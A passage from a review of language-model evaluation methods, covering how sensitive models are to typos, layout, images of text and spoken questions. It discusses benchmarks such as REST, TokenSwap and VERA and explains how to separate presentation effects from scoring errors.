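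These findings don't overturn *Flaw or Artifact?*. Its judge only had to check whether a response matched a stored answer, and its verdicts agreed closely with the students' (a kappa of 0.92 over all six benchmarks). But agreement was weaker on NarrativeQA (0.67), where answers are free-form phrases and the students also disagreed more with one another. A judge that works well on multiple-choice answers may not work as well on open-ended ones, or in a language it handles less well.

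### Where sensitivity remains

Models' answers to questions of opinion appear to be more sensitive to changes in the prompt than their answers to questions of fact. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) gave four families of open models three sets of factual multiple-choice questions and three sets of questions about values and beliefs, including a political questionnaire. They changed the prompts in seven ways and recorded how often a model gave its most common answer to each question.

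| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 94% | 93% |
| Spelling mistakes | 94% | 92% |
| Paraphrase | 94% | 89% |
| Different option labels | 83% | 77% |
| Different layout | 87% | 74% |
| Different option order | 49% | 33% |

The seventh change, a logically equivalent instruction, had about as little effect as synonyms. Rewording mattered less than how the prompt displayed the options, and the difference between factual and opinion questions was largest for layout and option order. This is probably because a learned fact keeps a model's answer steady, while its answers to opinion questions may depend more on incidental cues.

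The figures for option order may partly be a scoring artefact. If a model always chooses "agree" and the tester moves "agree" from A to D, the model's letter should change. A program that compares letters would score this change as inconsistent. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substituted labels back to the original options, but don't mention doing the same for shuffled options. The other rows avoid this problem, so they are better evidence of a gap between fact and opinion.

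A small change in the wording of a medical prompt can change the diagnosis or only the form of the response. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. The prompt asks for a diagnosis in JSON, a format that software can read, with fields named "answer" and "explanation". With the original prompt, the model correctly chose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. With different vocabulary, it made the same diagnosis but named the first field "My answer is". With a different sentence structure, it wrongly chose pulmonary oedema.

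A program looking for the "answer" field would mark both altered responses wrong, though only the second misdiagnosed the patient. The first failure is a scoring artefact if the claim is about diagnostic skill, but a real product failure if a hospital's software has to read the field. The tester should therefore record formatting errors and wrong diagnoses separately.

Alkaeed reports that models generally handled synonyms but often failed when the sentence structure changed. This is weak evidence about current products, because the study used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. At least one of its substitutions also changed the meaning, replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope" (the instrument).

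Some kinds of model are less sensitive to prompt changes than others. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models. They split the score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words, then measured how much these contributions changed when, for instance, "Answers" became "ANSWERS". The changes were smaller in larger models, in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. They were also smaller in dense models, which use the whole network for every token, than in mixture-of-experts models, which use only parts of it. Most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the final answer stayed the same.

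This measure can't replace testing the model's responses, because it is based on the probability that the model will produce the correct letter next. A new layout could change that probability just by changing how the model begins its response. The findings help a tester decide which models to examine most closely, but Sclar and colleagues still found substantial spreads in larger and instruction-tuned models.

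### Typing errors, numerals and scripts

A misspelt word is nearly the same as the correct one to a reader, but a tokenizer may split the misspelling into different and rarer pieces, so the model receives a noticeably different input. An extra or missing space between words can have the same effect.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, using six multiple-choice benchmarks. A judge model checked samples of every kind of change, and three people also checked the riskiest kinds. The changes kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases. The table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each type, averaged over the benchmarks.

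| Model | Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Except for GPT-5, the models in the table dropped less than a point on paraphrased questions, which fits the finding that rewording has little effect on average scores. Word-level changes lowered all of their scores more. But the table shows the worst change of each type, so it overstates the drop an ordinary user would see. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 points. The paraphrases may also be unusually easy for models to process, since GPT-4o wrote them.

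Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so, as they acknowledge, they can't separate the effect of a change from chance. This matters most for small differences and close rankings. A single change reordered the six open models in 63% of cases, but some of those models may have swapped places on a second run of the unchanged prompt. Chance probably doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points after the researchers added characters such as quotation marks and blank lines. But someone would have to read its responses to find out whether it chose wrong answers or wrote right ones in a form the scoring program missed.

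Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B lost more accuracy as the researchers added more typing errors, and pairs of changes usually lowered accuracy more than single changes did. To estimate ordinary performance, testers should copy the rate and kind of errors in real users' messages, because an arbitrary rate can make the same model look robust or fragile.

Step-by-step reasoning helps only a little. The most harmful word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points without it and 2.4 points with it.

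Reddy and colleagues found that replacing familiar digits with those of another script lowers accuracy much more. Their statistical analysis of three models links part of the loss to tokenization. Each additional token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%, with script, operation and prompt type held constant. But after adjusting for tokens per digit, the models still did worse with every other script in the analysis than with familiar digits, so tokenization isn't the whole explanation. The models have probably also seen much less arithmetic in those scripts.

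The surrounding text made a difference too. Writing the operation, such as "plus", in a language that uses the script helped, and so did writing the whole prompt in that language, but naming the script in the prompt didn't help noticeably. A test that puts Bengali digits into an English sentence can therefore underestimate how well a model works for someone who writes entirely in Bengali.

Switching between numerals and number words can affect the scoring as well as the model. Alkaeed lists "5 mg" and "five mg" as equivalent, which they are in a prescription. But a prompt that contains "five" may lead the model to answer in words, so the scorer has to accept both forms.

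Unusual encodings can also weaken safeguards, so a safety evaluation that uses only ordinary text may overstate how well they work.

### Attributing a difference to presentation

**Repeat the unchanged prompt.** The tester runs each version at least twice on the same questions, with the same settings. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* in one version and *q* in the other. The probability that two runs disagree about correctness is:

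- 2*p*(1 − *p*) for two runs of the first version
- 2*q*(1 − *q*) for two runs of the second version
- *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) for one run of each

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)². This is zero if the presentation makes no difference, so on average any excess over the repeat runs comes from the change of version. But the excess is a poor measure of the size of the effect. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.7, the versions disagree 34% of the time and the repeats 30%, an excess of only 4 points, although accuracy differs by 20. The tester should therefore report the difference in accuracy as well.

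Noisy models can look stable for the same reason. In *JudgeSense*, one setup of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating 62.8% of the time when the wording changed and 63.0% of the time when it didn't. The rates are nearly equal, but the judge's ratings varied so much under identical wording that the test could hardly have detected an effect of changing it. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results when a judge repeats its own rating less than 90% of the time. Testers with a model this noisy can run each version more times and compare the success rates on each question.

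Repeated runs are still necessary when the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, is set to zero, as it was for that DeepSeek judge. They are also necessary when the average score is steady. *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025) ran open models three times on questions about images and found that average accuracy varied by less than 0.3 points. That is steady enough for comparing averages, but not for comparing individual answers.

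To grade by meaning, the tester decides which answers are equivalent before looking at the results. For numbers and formulas, a program that converts between forms is usually enough, as on MATH. For free text, a better choice is a judge model that compares each response with a stored answer, using a fixed prompt and giving a yes-or-no verdict. The tester then rewords the judge's prompt and regrades a sample. If the conclusion changes, the result isn't ready to report.

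People should grade a sample of responses from every version by hand, without knowing which version produced them. Ismithdeen and colleagues found that the answers their program extracted matched the answers a person would infer in 99.7% of cases for one model and 99.3% for another. A program that scores one version accurately may do badly on another, so the sample has to cover each version. It also has to be large enough. If a grader finds no errors in 100 random responses, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which is enough to explain a small gap between versions. It is often more efficient to read every response to the questions whose result changed, then add a random sample of the rest to catch real changes that the scorer missed.

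After correcting the scoring errors, the tester can attribute the remaining gap to presentation if it is larger than the variation between repeat runs. Suppose a model scores 84% on 500 questions in one layout and 76% in another. The tester reads all the responses and finds that the scoring program rejected 25 correct answers in the second layout and made no other errors. Correcting these raises the second score to 81%. If repeat runs of each layout vary by less than a point, about 3 points of the original 8-point gap are a presentation effect on these questions, and the other 5 came from scoring errors.

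## Showing the same question as text and as an image

A model can fail on an image of a question because it misreads the words, or because it reads them correctly but answers worse than it would from text. A sharper image can fix only the misreading, so a test that compares text with images has to separate the two kinds of failure.

### How REST separates reading from answering

*Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests). It presents each question as typed text, as an image of that text, and in a mixed form with one part typed and the other shown as an image. In a fourth task, the model only transcribes the image. The main results cover the questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly.

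The researchers made the images easy to read, with black text on a white background at high resolution. They left out questions longer than 800 characters and questions with mathematical code. All three versions included an instruction to think step by step. A program then extracted the answer and counted any response in the wrong format as incorrect.

Most of the questions come from existing sets: MMLU, the ARC science questions and GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. Models may have seen such questions as text during training, which would unfairly favour the typed version. The researchers therefore generated 150 new puzzles in which letters stand for whole numbers from 1 to 9. A clue might be 2A + B = 15, and the model might have to work out 3B − A + 2C. No model could have memorised the answers, and the puzzles use only a few symbols, which are easy to recognise.

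A model that transcribes a question correctly may still misread it when solving the problem in a separate run. Leaving out misread questions makes sense only if the claim is about reasoning. For someone who photographs a receipt, a misread price is still a failure, so a tester should report the scores with and without those questions.

### Three measures of consistency

Suppose a model answers ten multiple-choice questions in all three forms:

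| Question | Correct answer | Text | Image | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | D |
| 3 | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | C | C | C | C |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| 6 | B | B | C | B |
| 7 | D | D | A | A |
| 8 | C | B | C | C |
| 9 | A | D | D | D |
| 10 | B | A | C | D |

The *Render-Equivalence Rate* is the share of questions that the model answers the same way in all three forms, so it is item-level consistency applied to these forms. Here it is 60%, because the model's answers match on questions 1 to 5 and on question 9, where it gives the same wrong answer each time.

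*Max Modal Coverage* is the share of questions the model solves in at least one form. The model solves questions 1 to 8 out of 10, so its coverage is 80%.

The *Cross-Modality Failure Rate* is the share of those solved questions that the model gets wrong in at least one other form. The model fails this way on questions 6, 7 and 8, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. The share of questions the model solves in every form is the coverage multiplied by one minus this rate, which is 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%.

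### What the 15 models did

None of the 15 models was fully consistent. The table gives results for eight of them, on questions they had transcribed perfectly. The first two columns are averages over the four question sets.

| Model | Same answer in every form | Failed in at least one form, of questions solved | MMLU, text | MMLU, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 8.7% | 89.3% | 87.8% |
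| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 8.9% | 90.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 13.6% | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 19.6% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.3% | 26.0% | 84.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 40.3% | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9% | 82.3% | 47.0% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 98.0% | 29.5% | 25.3% |

InternVL3-14B's average MMLU scores are nearly identical for text and images, but it failed in at least one form on 17.8% of the MMLU questions it could solve. Larger models weren't much more consistent. InternVL3-78B gave the same answer in every form on 80.8% of questions, only 2.4 points more than InternVL3-14B.

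The lowest score partly reflects a failure to follow instructions. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny copied the example in the prompt instead of transcribing the equations, so it read no puzzles correctly and scored zero for consistency on that set. Weak models also score low because their wrong answers to open-ended questions rarely match across formats.

Chance could explain much of the inconsistency at the top of the table. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 97% of the time, whatever its form. It would get all three versions right 91.3% of the time (0.97³), so it would fail in at least one form on about 8.7% of the questions it could solve. GPT-5-mini's score is also 8.7%, so chance alone could produce it. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but GPT-5-mini doesn't offer that setting, and they report no repeat runs of the same version. For this model, 8.7% is better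 read as an upper limit on the inconsistency caused by form.

The large gaps in average accuracy are harder to attribute to chance. GPT-4o-mini lost 7.4 points on MMLU when the questions were shown as images, and Phi-4 lost 15.6. Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models inherently do better with text, but the results on their new puzzles support this only weakly. Nine models scored higher with text and six with images, and some of the differences are only one or two puzzles out of 150. Part of the advantage of text on the older sets may therefore be due to models having memorised the questions.

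### Resolution, colour and font

REST+ is a harder version of REST that shows each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten different images. Nine combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth has coloured text. On 72.1% of questions, the best model, InternVL3-14B, gave the same answer to the text and to every image it transcribed correctly. This figure isn't comparable with the REST scores, which cover only three versions of each question.

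Lower resolution hurt some models by making the text harder to read. The table compares 50 and 200 dots per inch.

| Model | Perfect transcriptions, 50 / 200 | Accuracy on all images, 50 / 200 | Accuracy on correctly transcribed images, 50 / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4% / 94.3% | 73.4% / 83.8% | 82.1% / 83.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6% / 97.1% | 83.1% / 87.5% | 84.0% / 87.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.9% / 92.9% | 71.6% / 70.9% | 76.1% / 71.4% |

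Most of Claude Haiku's loss disappears when the misread images are left out, but most of GPT-5-mini's remains. Gemma did better at the lower resolution, perhaps because the blurred questions it could still read were easier. Selecting easier questions in this way could also hide real losses in the other models, so a tester should compare resolutions on questions that the model read correctly at both.

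Van Sprang and colleagues also report that most models did better with red or yellow text than with black. This finding is doubtful because the red and yellow questions may have been easier. The researchers assigned six colours in rotation, so each colour appeared on a different set of about 180 questions, and they compared each colour's score with the score for black text on all the questions. To isolate the effect of colour, they would have had to compare black and coloured versions of the same questions.

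Font made little difference in REST+, usually changing accuracy by less than two points. But *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the font could shift accuracy by as much as 38 points, with a handwriting font lowering it the most. Sun and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because REST measures consistency rather than accuracy, but van Sprang and colleagues also reported accuracy by font. A likelier reason is that the studies used different fonts and prompts. REST prompts models to reason step by step in every form, while Sun and colleagues' standard prompts don't.

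### Why transcribing first doesn't reliably help

A model that does better with text might be helped by transcribing the image before answering. In REST, this raised GPT-5-mini's scores by about one point but lowered GPT-4o-mini's MMLU score by 5 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 10.1 points on the equations and lost 3.5 on MMLU. These results cover only images the models could already read, so a transcript gave them no new information. The transcript also took up part of a limited response length.

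Transcription can also help because some models reason less when they receive an image. On GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters in response to text and 32 in response to an image. The table shows how two models scored on the same problems.

| Form of the question | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 93.6% | 95.8% |
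| Image | 30.7% | 96.5% |
| Image, with transcription and answer in one response | 56.9% | 77.9% |
| Image, with the transcript then sent back as a new text question | 94.8% | 68.2% |

Qwen recovered fully when it received its own transcript as an ordinary text question, so it must have read the images well enough. GPT-5.2 had no gap to close, and the extra transcription step only introduced errors. Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen to respond to images with the reasoning it had written for the text versions. This raised its image score to 92.7%, which supports their view that missing reasoning, rather than poor reading, caused most of the gap.

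But some of their scores depend heavily on where the instructions appear. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K when one image contained both the question and the instructions, but 4.5% when the instructions were typed next to the image. The question was an image both times, so the image can't explain the drop. Pixtral-12B scored only 3.8% on the text questions but 75.9% when told to transcribe the images first, so its text score clearly understates its ability. Before attributing a difference in scores to the image, a tester should ask for reasoning in every form, keep the instructions in the same place and compare response lengths.

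### Similarity inside the model

Van Sprang and colleagues also looked for an internal cause. They gave the open models 1,000 photographs, the typed name of the main object in each, and images of the written names. At each layer of the network, they averaged the vectors for each input and checked how often the typed name closest to an image was the correct one. Models that matched more images correctly tended to score higher on REST.

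This correlation doesn't show that closer internal representations make answers more consistent. A better-trained model might do well on both measures for unrelated reasons. The comparison also covers only about a dozen models and uses names of objects rather than the REST questions. The researchers note that a causal test would bring the representations closer together and check whether consistency improves. Juan and colleagues changed internal values in their experiment on Gemma 4, but they tested only that model and only simple sums.

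### Changing notation and modality together

REST changes the modality but keeps the notation fixed. The multiplication benchmark by Balter and colleagues varies both, along with the number of digits and how many of them are zero. Varying several factors can show whether two changes hurt performance more together than separately.

They fitted a curve to each model's results in each form:

*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*C*))

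*C* is the difficulty measure (total digits × non-zero digits), and the fitted constants β₀ and β₁ set where the curve starts and how fast it falls. The table gives the value of *C* at which accuracy is one half, which is −β₀/β₁. If no digits are zero, multiplying a three-digit number by a four-digit number has a difficulty of 49, and multiplying two four-digit numbers has a difficulty of 64.

| Model | Numerals, text | Words, text | Numerals, image | Words, image | Audio |
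|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.3 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 50.8 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 60.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o | 53.0 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 49.6 | – |

For GPT-5.4, writing the numbers in words lowered the value by 0.7, and showing numerals as an image lowered it by 1.7. Doing both lowered it by 8.0. For Grok, the drops were 4.6, 8.0 and 19.1, in the same order. A tester who tried each change separately would have badly underestimated their combined effect.

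This effect is much smaller on easy problems. For 47 × 36, the curves fitted to Grok's results predict 99.8% accuracy with typed numerals and 95.5% with images of number words. For a three-digit number times a four-digit number without zeros, they predict 92% with typed numerals and 54% with the images.

The two audio results show no loss compared with text. However, the GPT-4o figure comes from a separate audio version of the model, so it doesn't compare the same model on text and audio. The recordings were also controlled, unlike much of what voice products receive. Few other models could take such a test. According to *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026), Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 family don't accept audio.

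### Results for newer models

REST tested mostly small models from 2025 and turned extended reasoning off, or set it to the minimum, for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Stronger models lose much less accuracy when text is shown as an image. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 scored 92.3% on MMLU as text and 90.9% as images. On the harder GPQA questions, it scored 81.3% as text and 80.1% as images, a difference of five questions out of 448.

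*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 1,516 MMLU questions with words such as "cards" or "gas tank" replaced by pictures of those things. It also tested nine of the models with images of the written words in place of the pictures. The table gives the accuracy of five of these nine models.

| Model | All text | Some words as images of text | Same words as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
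| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |

The first three models scored less than a point lower when written words were shown as images. Their averages were so high that at most 4.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers can have changed between right and wrong. But the questions were easy for these models, because the researchers had kept only those that an older model answered correctly as text. GPT-5.4's and Grok 4.20's losses on multiplication suggest that harder problems would show larger gaps.

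Pictures of objects caused larger losses, averaging 19.6 points over all 42 models. Reasoning models lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger, so a comparison within one family is more informative. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 18.4 points, and its reasoning version lost 10.9.

Part of this loss comes from the pictures themselves. When two people chose a picture's intended word from four options, they were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. Each question contained 4.6 pictures on average, so if the errors were spread evenly, a person would misidentify at least one picture in more than a third of the questions. The share is probably lower because the errors clustered in specialised subjects such as virology, but pictures still replace words less exactly than images of text do.

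Chess positions avoid most of this ambiguity because they can be described exactly. In a small extension of REST, van Sprang and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a bishop could capture a pawn. GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% correctly from a text description, 94.0% from a diagram and 61.5% from a photograph of the board. A good score on clean images of text is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will do on photographs.

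Newer models have since replaced all of these. The results suggest that a current model will do almost as well on clear images of ordinary questions as on the same questions in text, but current models still need to be tested on difficult problems, photographs and combinations of changes.

### When the system turns text into images

Sometimes the system, rather than the user, decides whether the model receives text or an image. Some systems convert documents into page images before the model receives them, because an image can take fewer tokens than the text it contains. According to van Sprang and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-OCR, a model for reading documents, reported 97% reading accuracy when one image token replaced ten text tokens. If a product works this way, a benchmark of typed questions tests its model on a form it may rarely receive.

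How many tokens an image saves depends on the model. At the lowest resolution in REST+, Qwen2.5-VL-32B used an average of 106 tokens for an image and 142 for the text, and was 1.8 points more accurate with images. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 tokens for an image at any resolution and 168 for the text. Of the open models in the test, only Qwen2.5-VL-32B both used fewer tokens and scored higher with images. The questions were short, and images may save more tokens on long documents.

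A model that reads text accurately can still make serious errors. If it reads each character correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, it will read a ten-digit account number correctly only 74% of the time. Reading well also doesn't guarantee useful answers. DeepSeek-OCR transcribed the REST equations perfectly with its recommended prompt, but scored zero on the reasoning questions because it couldn't follow the instructions.

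Models sometimes do better with images of real pages than with the text. Sun and colleagues gave five models questions about scientific papers, with either the extracted text or images of the pages. All five scored higher with the images, and GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% to 77.3%. The researchers suggest that this is because models have seen many such pages in training. But the images also included tables and figures missing from the text, which may have helped even though the researchers removed questions that depended on them. On Wikipedia passages, however, GPT-5.2 scored lower with screenshots (94.0%) than with text (97.5%).

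A tester evaluating a product that converts documents to images should upload the original files and let the product convert them at its usual resolution. Also sending the extracted text to the same model shows how much the conversion reduces accuracy. Some of the questions should depend on a single digit or a small "not", since a model can misread these and still understand the rest of the page. The tester has to repeat the comparison when the developer changes the resolution, even if the model stays the same.

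## Asking the same question aloud

Comparing a spoken question with a typed one is harder than comparing an image with text, because companies often sell voice and text as separate products that run different models. A lower score by voice may come from the sound, the model or the time the product allows for an answer.

### Two kinds of voice system

In a *cascaded* system, one program transcribes the recording, a text model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it out. A *direct* system feeds the sound into one model, which may also generate the spoken reply. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (Shih, Raj and colleagues, 2025) explains that a direct system can use the speaker's tone as well as the words, and avoids the delay of passing text from one program to the next.

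A score on typed questions is a better guide to spoken performance for a cascade than for a direct system. A cascade gives its text model a transcript of the speech, so the typed score should carry over except where the transcript is wrong or loses formatting. In a direct system, the model has to answer from the speech itself. Developers usually make such a model by training an existing text model further on speech, according to Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*. That training can also change how the model handles typed questions.

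Some products combine the two designs. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a model that listens and speaks at the same time but passes harder work to other OpenAI models. A tester has to know which model answered before attributing a mistake to the voice input.

### What VERA compared

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (VERA), a benchmark by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), provides the best-known figure for how much performance drops when questions are asked aloud. The researchers started with about 22,000 questions from five text benchmarks. Language models removed questions that needed a diagram or were too hard for a listener to remember, then rewrote the rest for speech. For example, "2024" became "twenty twenty-four", and a bare equation became a request for help with an algebra problem. Another language model graded the rewrites, and a speech synthesiser turned the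 2,931 that remained into recordings with varied voices. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found the logic intact.

The text models received the same rewritten questions, so wording doesn't explain the gap. The table shows accuracy for four of the systems. LiveAnswer is a cascade that the researchers built around GPT-5.

| Questions | GPT-5, text (low effort) | GPT-4o, text | GPT-realtime, voice | LiveAnswer, voice |
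|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.8% | 10.4% | 6.1% | 59.1% |
| Web research | 12.3% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 13.0% |
| Graduate science | 42.2% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 31.7% |
| Finding items in a long text | 80.8% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Short factual questions | 48.3% | 37.5% | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| **Average** | **51.7%** | **16.5%** | **11.3%** | **27.0%** |

The headline gap of 40.4 percentage points is GPT-5's average score minus GPT-realtime's. The gap was smallest on web research (11.5 points), where GPT-5 also failed most questions, and largest on mathematics (68.7) and long texts (71.5). In the long-text task, only the question was spoken, and the text was supplied as a document.

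But the size of the gap depends largely on the choice of text model. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, and in this test it could search the web, which GPT-realtime could not. The average gap is 5.2 points when the text model is GPT-4o, an older model that also had web search. Comparing Google's models raises the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.6% in text and its audio version 10.3%, both with search, but the text version took 27 seconds to begin its answer and the audio version less than one.

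Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they compared products with different designs and can't isolate the effect of modality. The 40.4-point difference is useful to someone deciding in 2025 whether to move a service from GPT-5 to GPT-realtime, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy GPT-5, or any other model, would lose if it received the same question as sound. To measure that, a tester has to change only the input and keep the model, instructions, tools, reasoning effort and response limit fixed.

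The researchers suspect that the main cause is the need to speak without delay, since a model can't take back words it has already said. In LiveAnswer, which was meant to test this, GPT-5 worked on a transcript of the question while a faster model, Llama 3.3 70B, narrated its progress. The system recovered most of the loss in mathematics but still averaged 24.7 points below GPT-5 in text. The researchers note that its near-zero score on long texts may be a system fault, and without that task the gap shrinks to 10.7 points. GPT-5 received only the transcript, so the remaining gap can't come from it handling sound badly. Lin and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the narrator, which introduced contradictions when it put GPT-5's reasoning into speech.

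They also gave Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, more time to think. Its average went from 1.7% to 1.5%, but this is a poor test of whether thinking time helps, because the model solved none of the mathematics problems either way.

### Holding the model fixed

Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, compared each speech model with the text model it was made from. They used typed and spoken versions of six multiple-choice tests of knowledge, language and everyday reasoning. They also gave the speech models the typed questions, which separates the effect of the sound from the effect of the extra training.

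| System | Original text model, typed | Speech model, typed | Speech model, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 81.6% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 83.5% | 69.9% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 71.4% | 69.2% | 53.7% |
| DiVA-Llama3.1-8B | 78.7% | 75.7% | 52.6% |

Only the drop between the last two columns is a presentation effect. It ranges from under 2 points for Qwen2.5-Omni to 23 for DiVA. GLM-4-Voice lost 20 points in total, but about two thirds of that loss occurred even with typed questions. A cascade built on the same text model as Qwen2.5-Omni lost 2.2 points from transcription, scoring 79.4%.

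These tests are fairly easy, and the gap widens on harder problems, as it did in VERA. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored lower on spoken mathematics than its original text model, by 7.9 points at elementary level, 18.7 at high-school level and 32.6 at college level. The text model scored between 80% and 82% at all three levels. Some of the gap may come from mathematical skill lost in speech training, because they didn't compare Qwen2.5-Omni's spoken results with its own results on typed problems. Their own model, which receives a transcript and a summary of how the words were spoken, lost only 0.7, 3.5 and 10.9 points.

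An average gap can also come almost entirely from one kind of question. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (Hsu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 72.7% on reasoning questions when they were typed and 59.9% when the same questions were spoken. On puzzles where each person in a chain calls the next a liar or truthful, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 52.0%, about the level of guessing. On the three other kinds of question, it fell by between 0 and 8 points.

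*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern in a Qwen model and in Phi-4, and attributes it to difficulty keeping track of who is who. Prompting the models to list the people first raised accuracy on the spoken versions of these puzzles by 16.4 and 24.4 points. On the typed versions, the same prompt raised Qwen's accuracy by 8.8 points and lowered Phi-4's by 4.4. When these puzzles were excluded, Qwen did slightly better with speech than with text.

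Individual answers changed more than the averages did. In a further run by Hsu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 1,000 questions in both typed and spoken form. It got 233 right only when they were typed and 107 right only when they were spoken. Its accuracy was therefore 12.6 points higher on typed questions, but the result differed between the two forms for 34% of the questions. Lucky guesses probably account for many of the 107, because each question had only two possible answers.

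Transcribing the question first doesn't always help. It raised the spoken score on these reasoning questions from 59.9% to 67.4% but lowered it on a spoken version of MMLU from 70.2% to 59.2%. Hsu and colleagues caution that transcribing first changes the prompt's format as well as its words, so transcription errors may not fully explain the drop.

Training can also narrow the gap quickly. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), a version of Phi-4 scored 79.8% on spoken questions after training, above the 78.4% it had scored on typed questions before training. Its typed score also rose, to 83.8%, leaving a gap of 4 points. A gap measured on one version of a model is therefore poor evidence of the gap in the next version.

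### Voice models at the end of 2026

Many voice models can now reason in text before they speak. When Shih and colleagues trained the open speech model Moshi to do this, its accuracy on spoken reasoning tasks rose 2.4-fold on average. Commercial developers let users set the amount of reasoning, and this setting greatly affects accuracy. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs Big Bench Audio, a set of difficult spoken reasoning questions. On its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 scores 96.6% at high effort and 71.8% at minimal effort. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* reports 95.9% and 70.5% for its own model.

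The input is speech in every case, so modality can't explain these 25-point differences. They are larger than the losses Cuervo and colleagues measured for any of their speech models when questions were spoken instead of typed. Customers may also get lower performance than the best published score, because OpenAI sets GPT-Realtime-2 to low effort by default.

The table gives results from the December 2026 leaderboard. In τ-Voice 2.0, the model carries out tasks for a simulated caller. The last column comes from live conversations with people about everyday errands, such as booking a dental appointment.

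| Model | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice 2.0 | Success in live conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2% | 54.6% | 87.4% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 4 Live, high effort | 98.3% | 75.0% | 90.8% |
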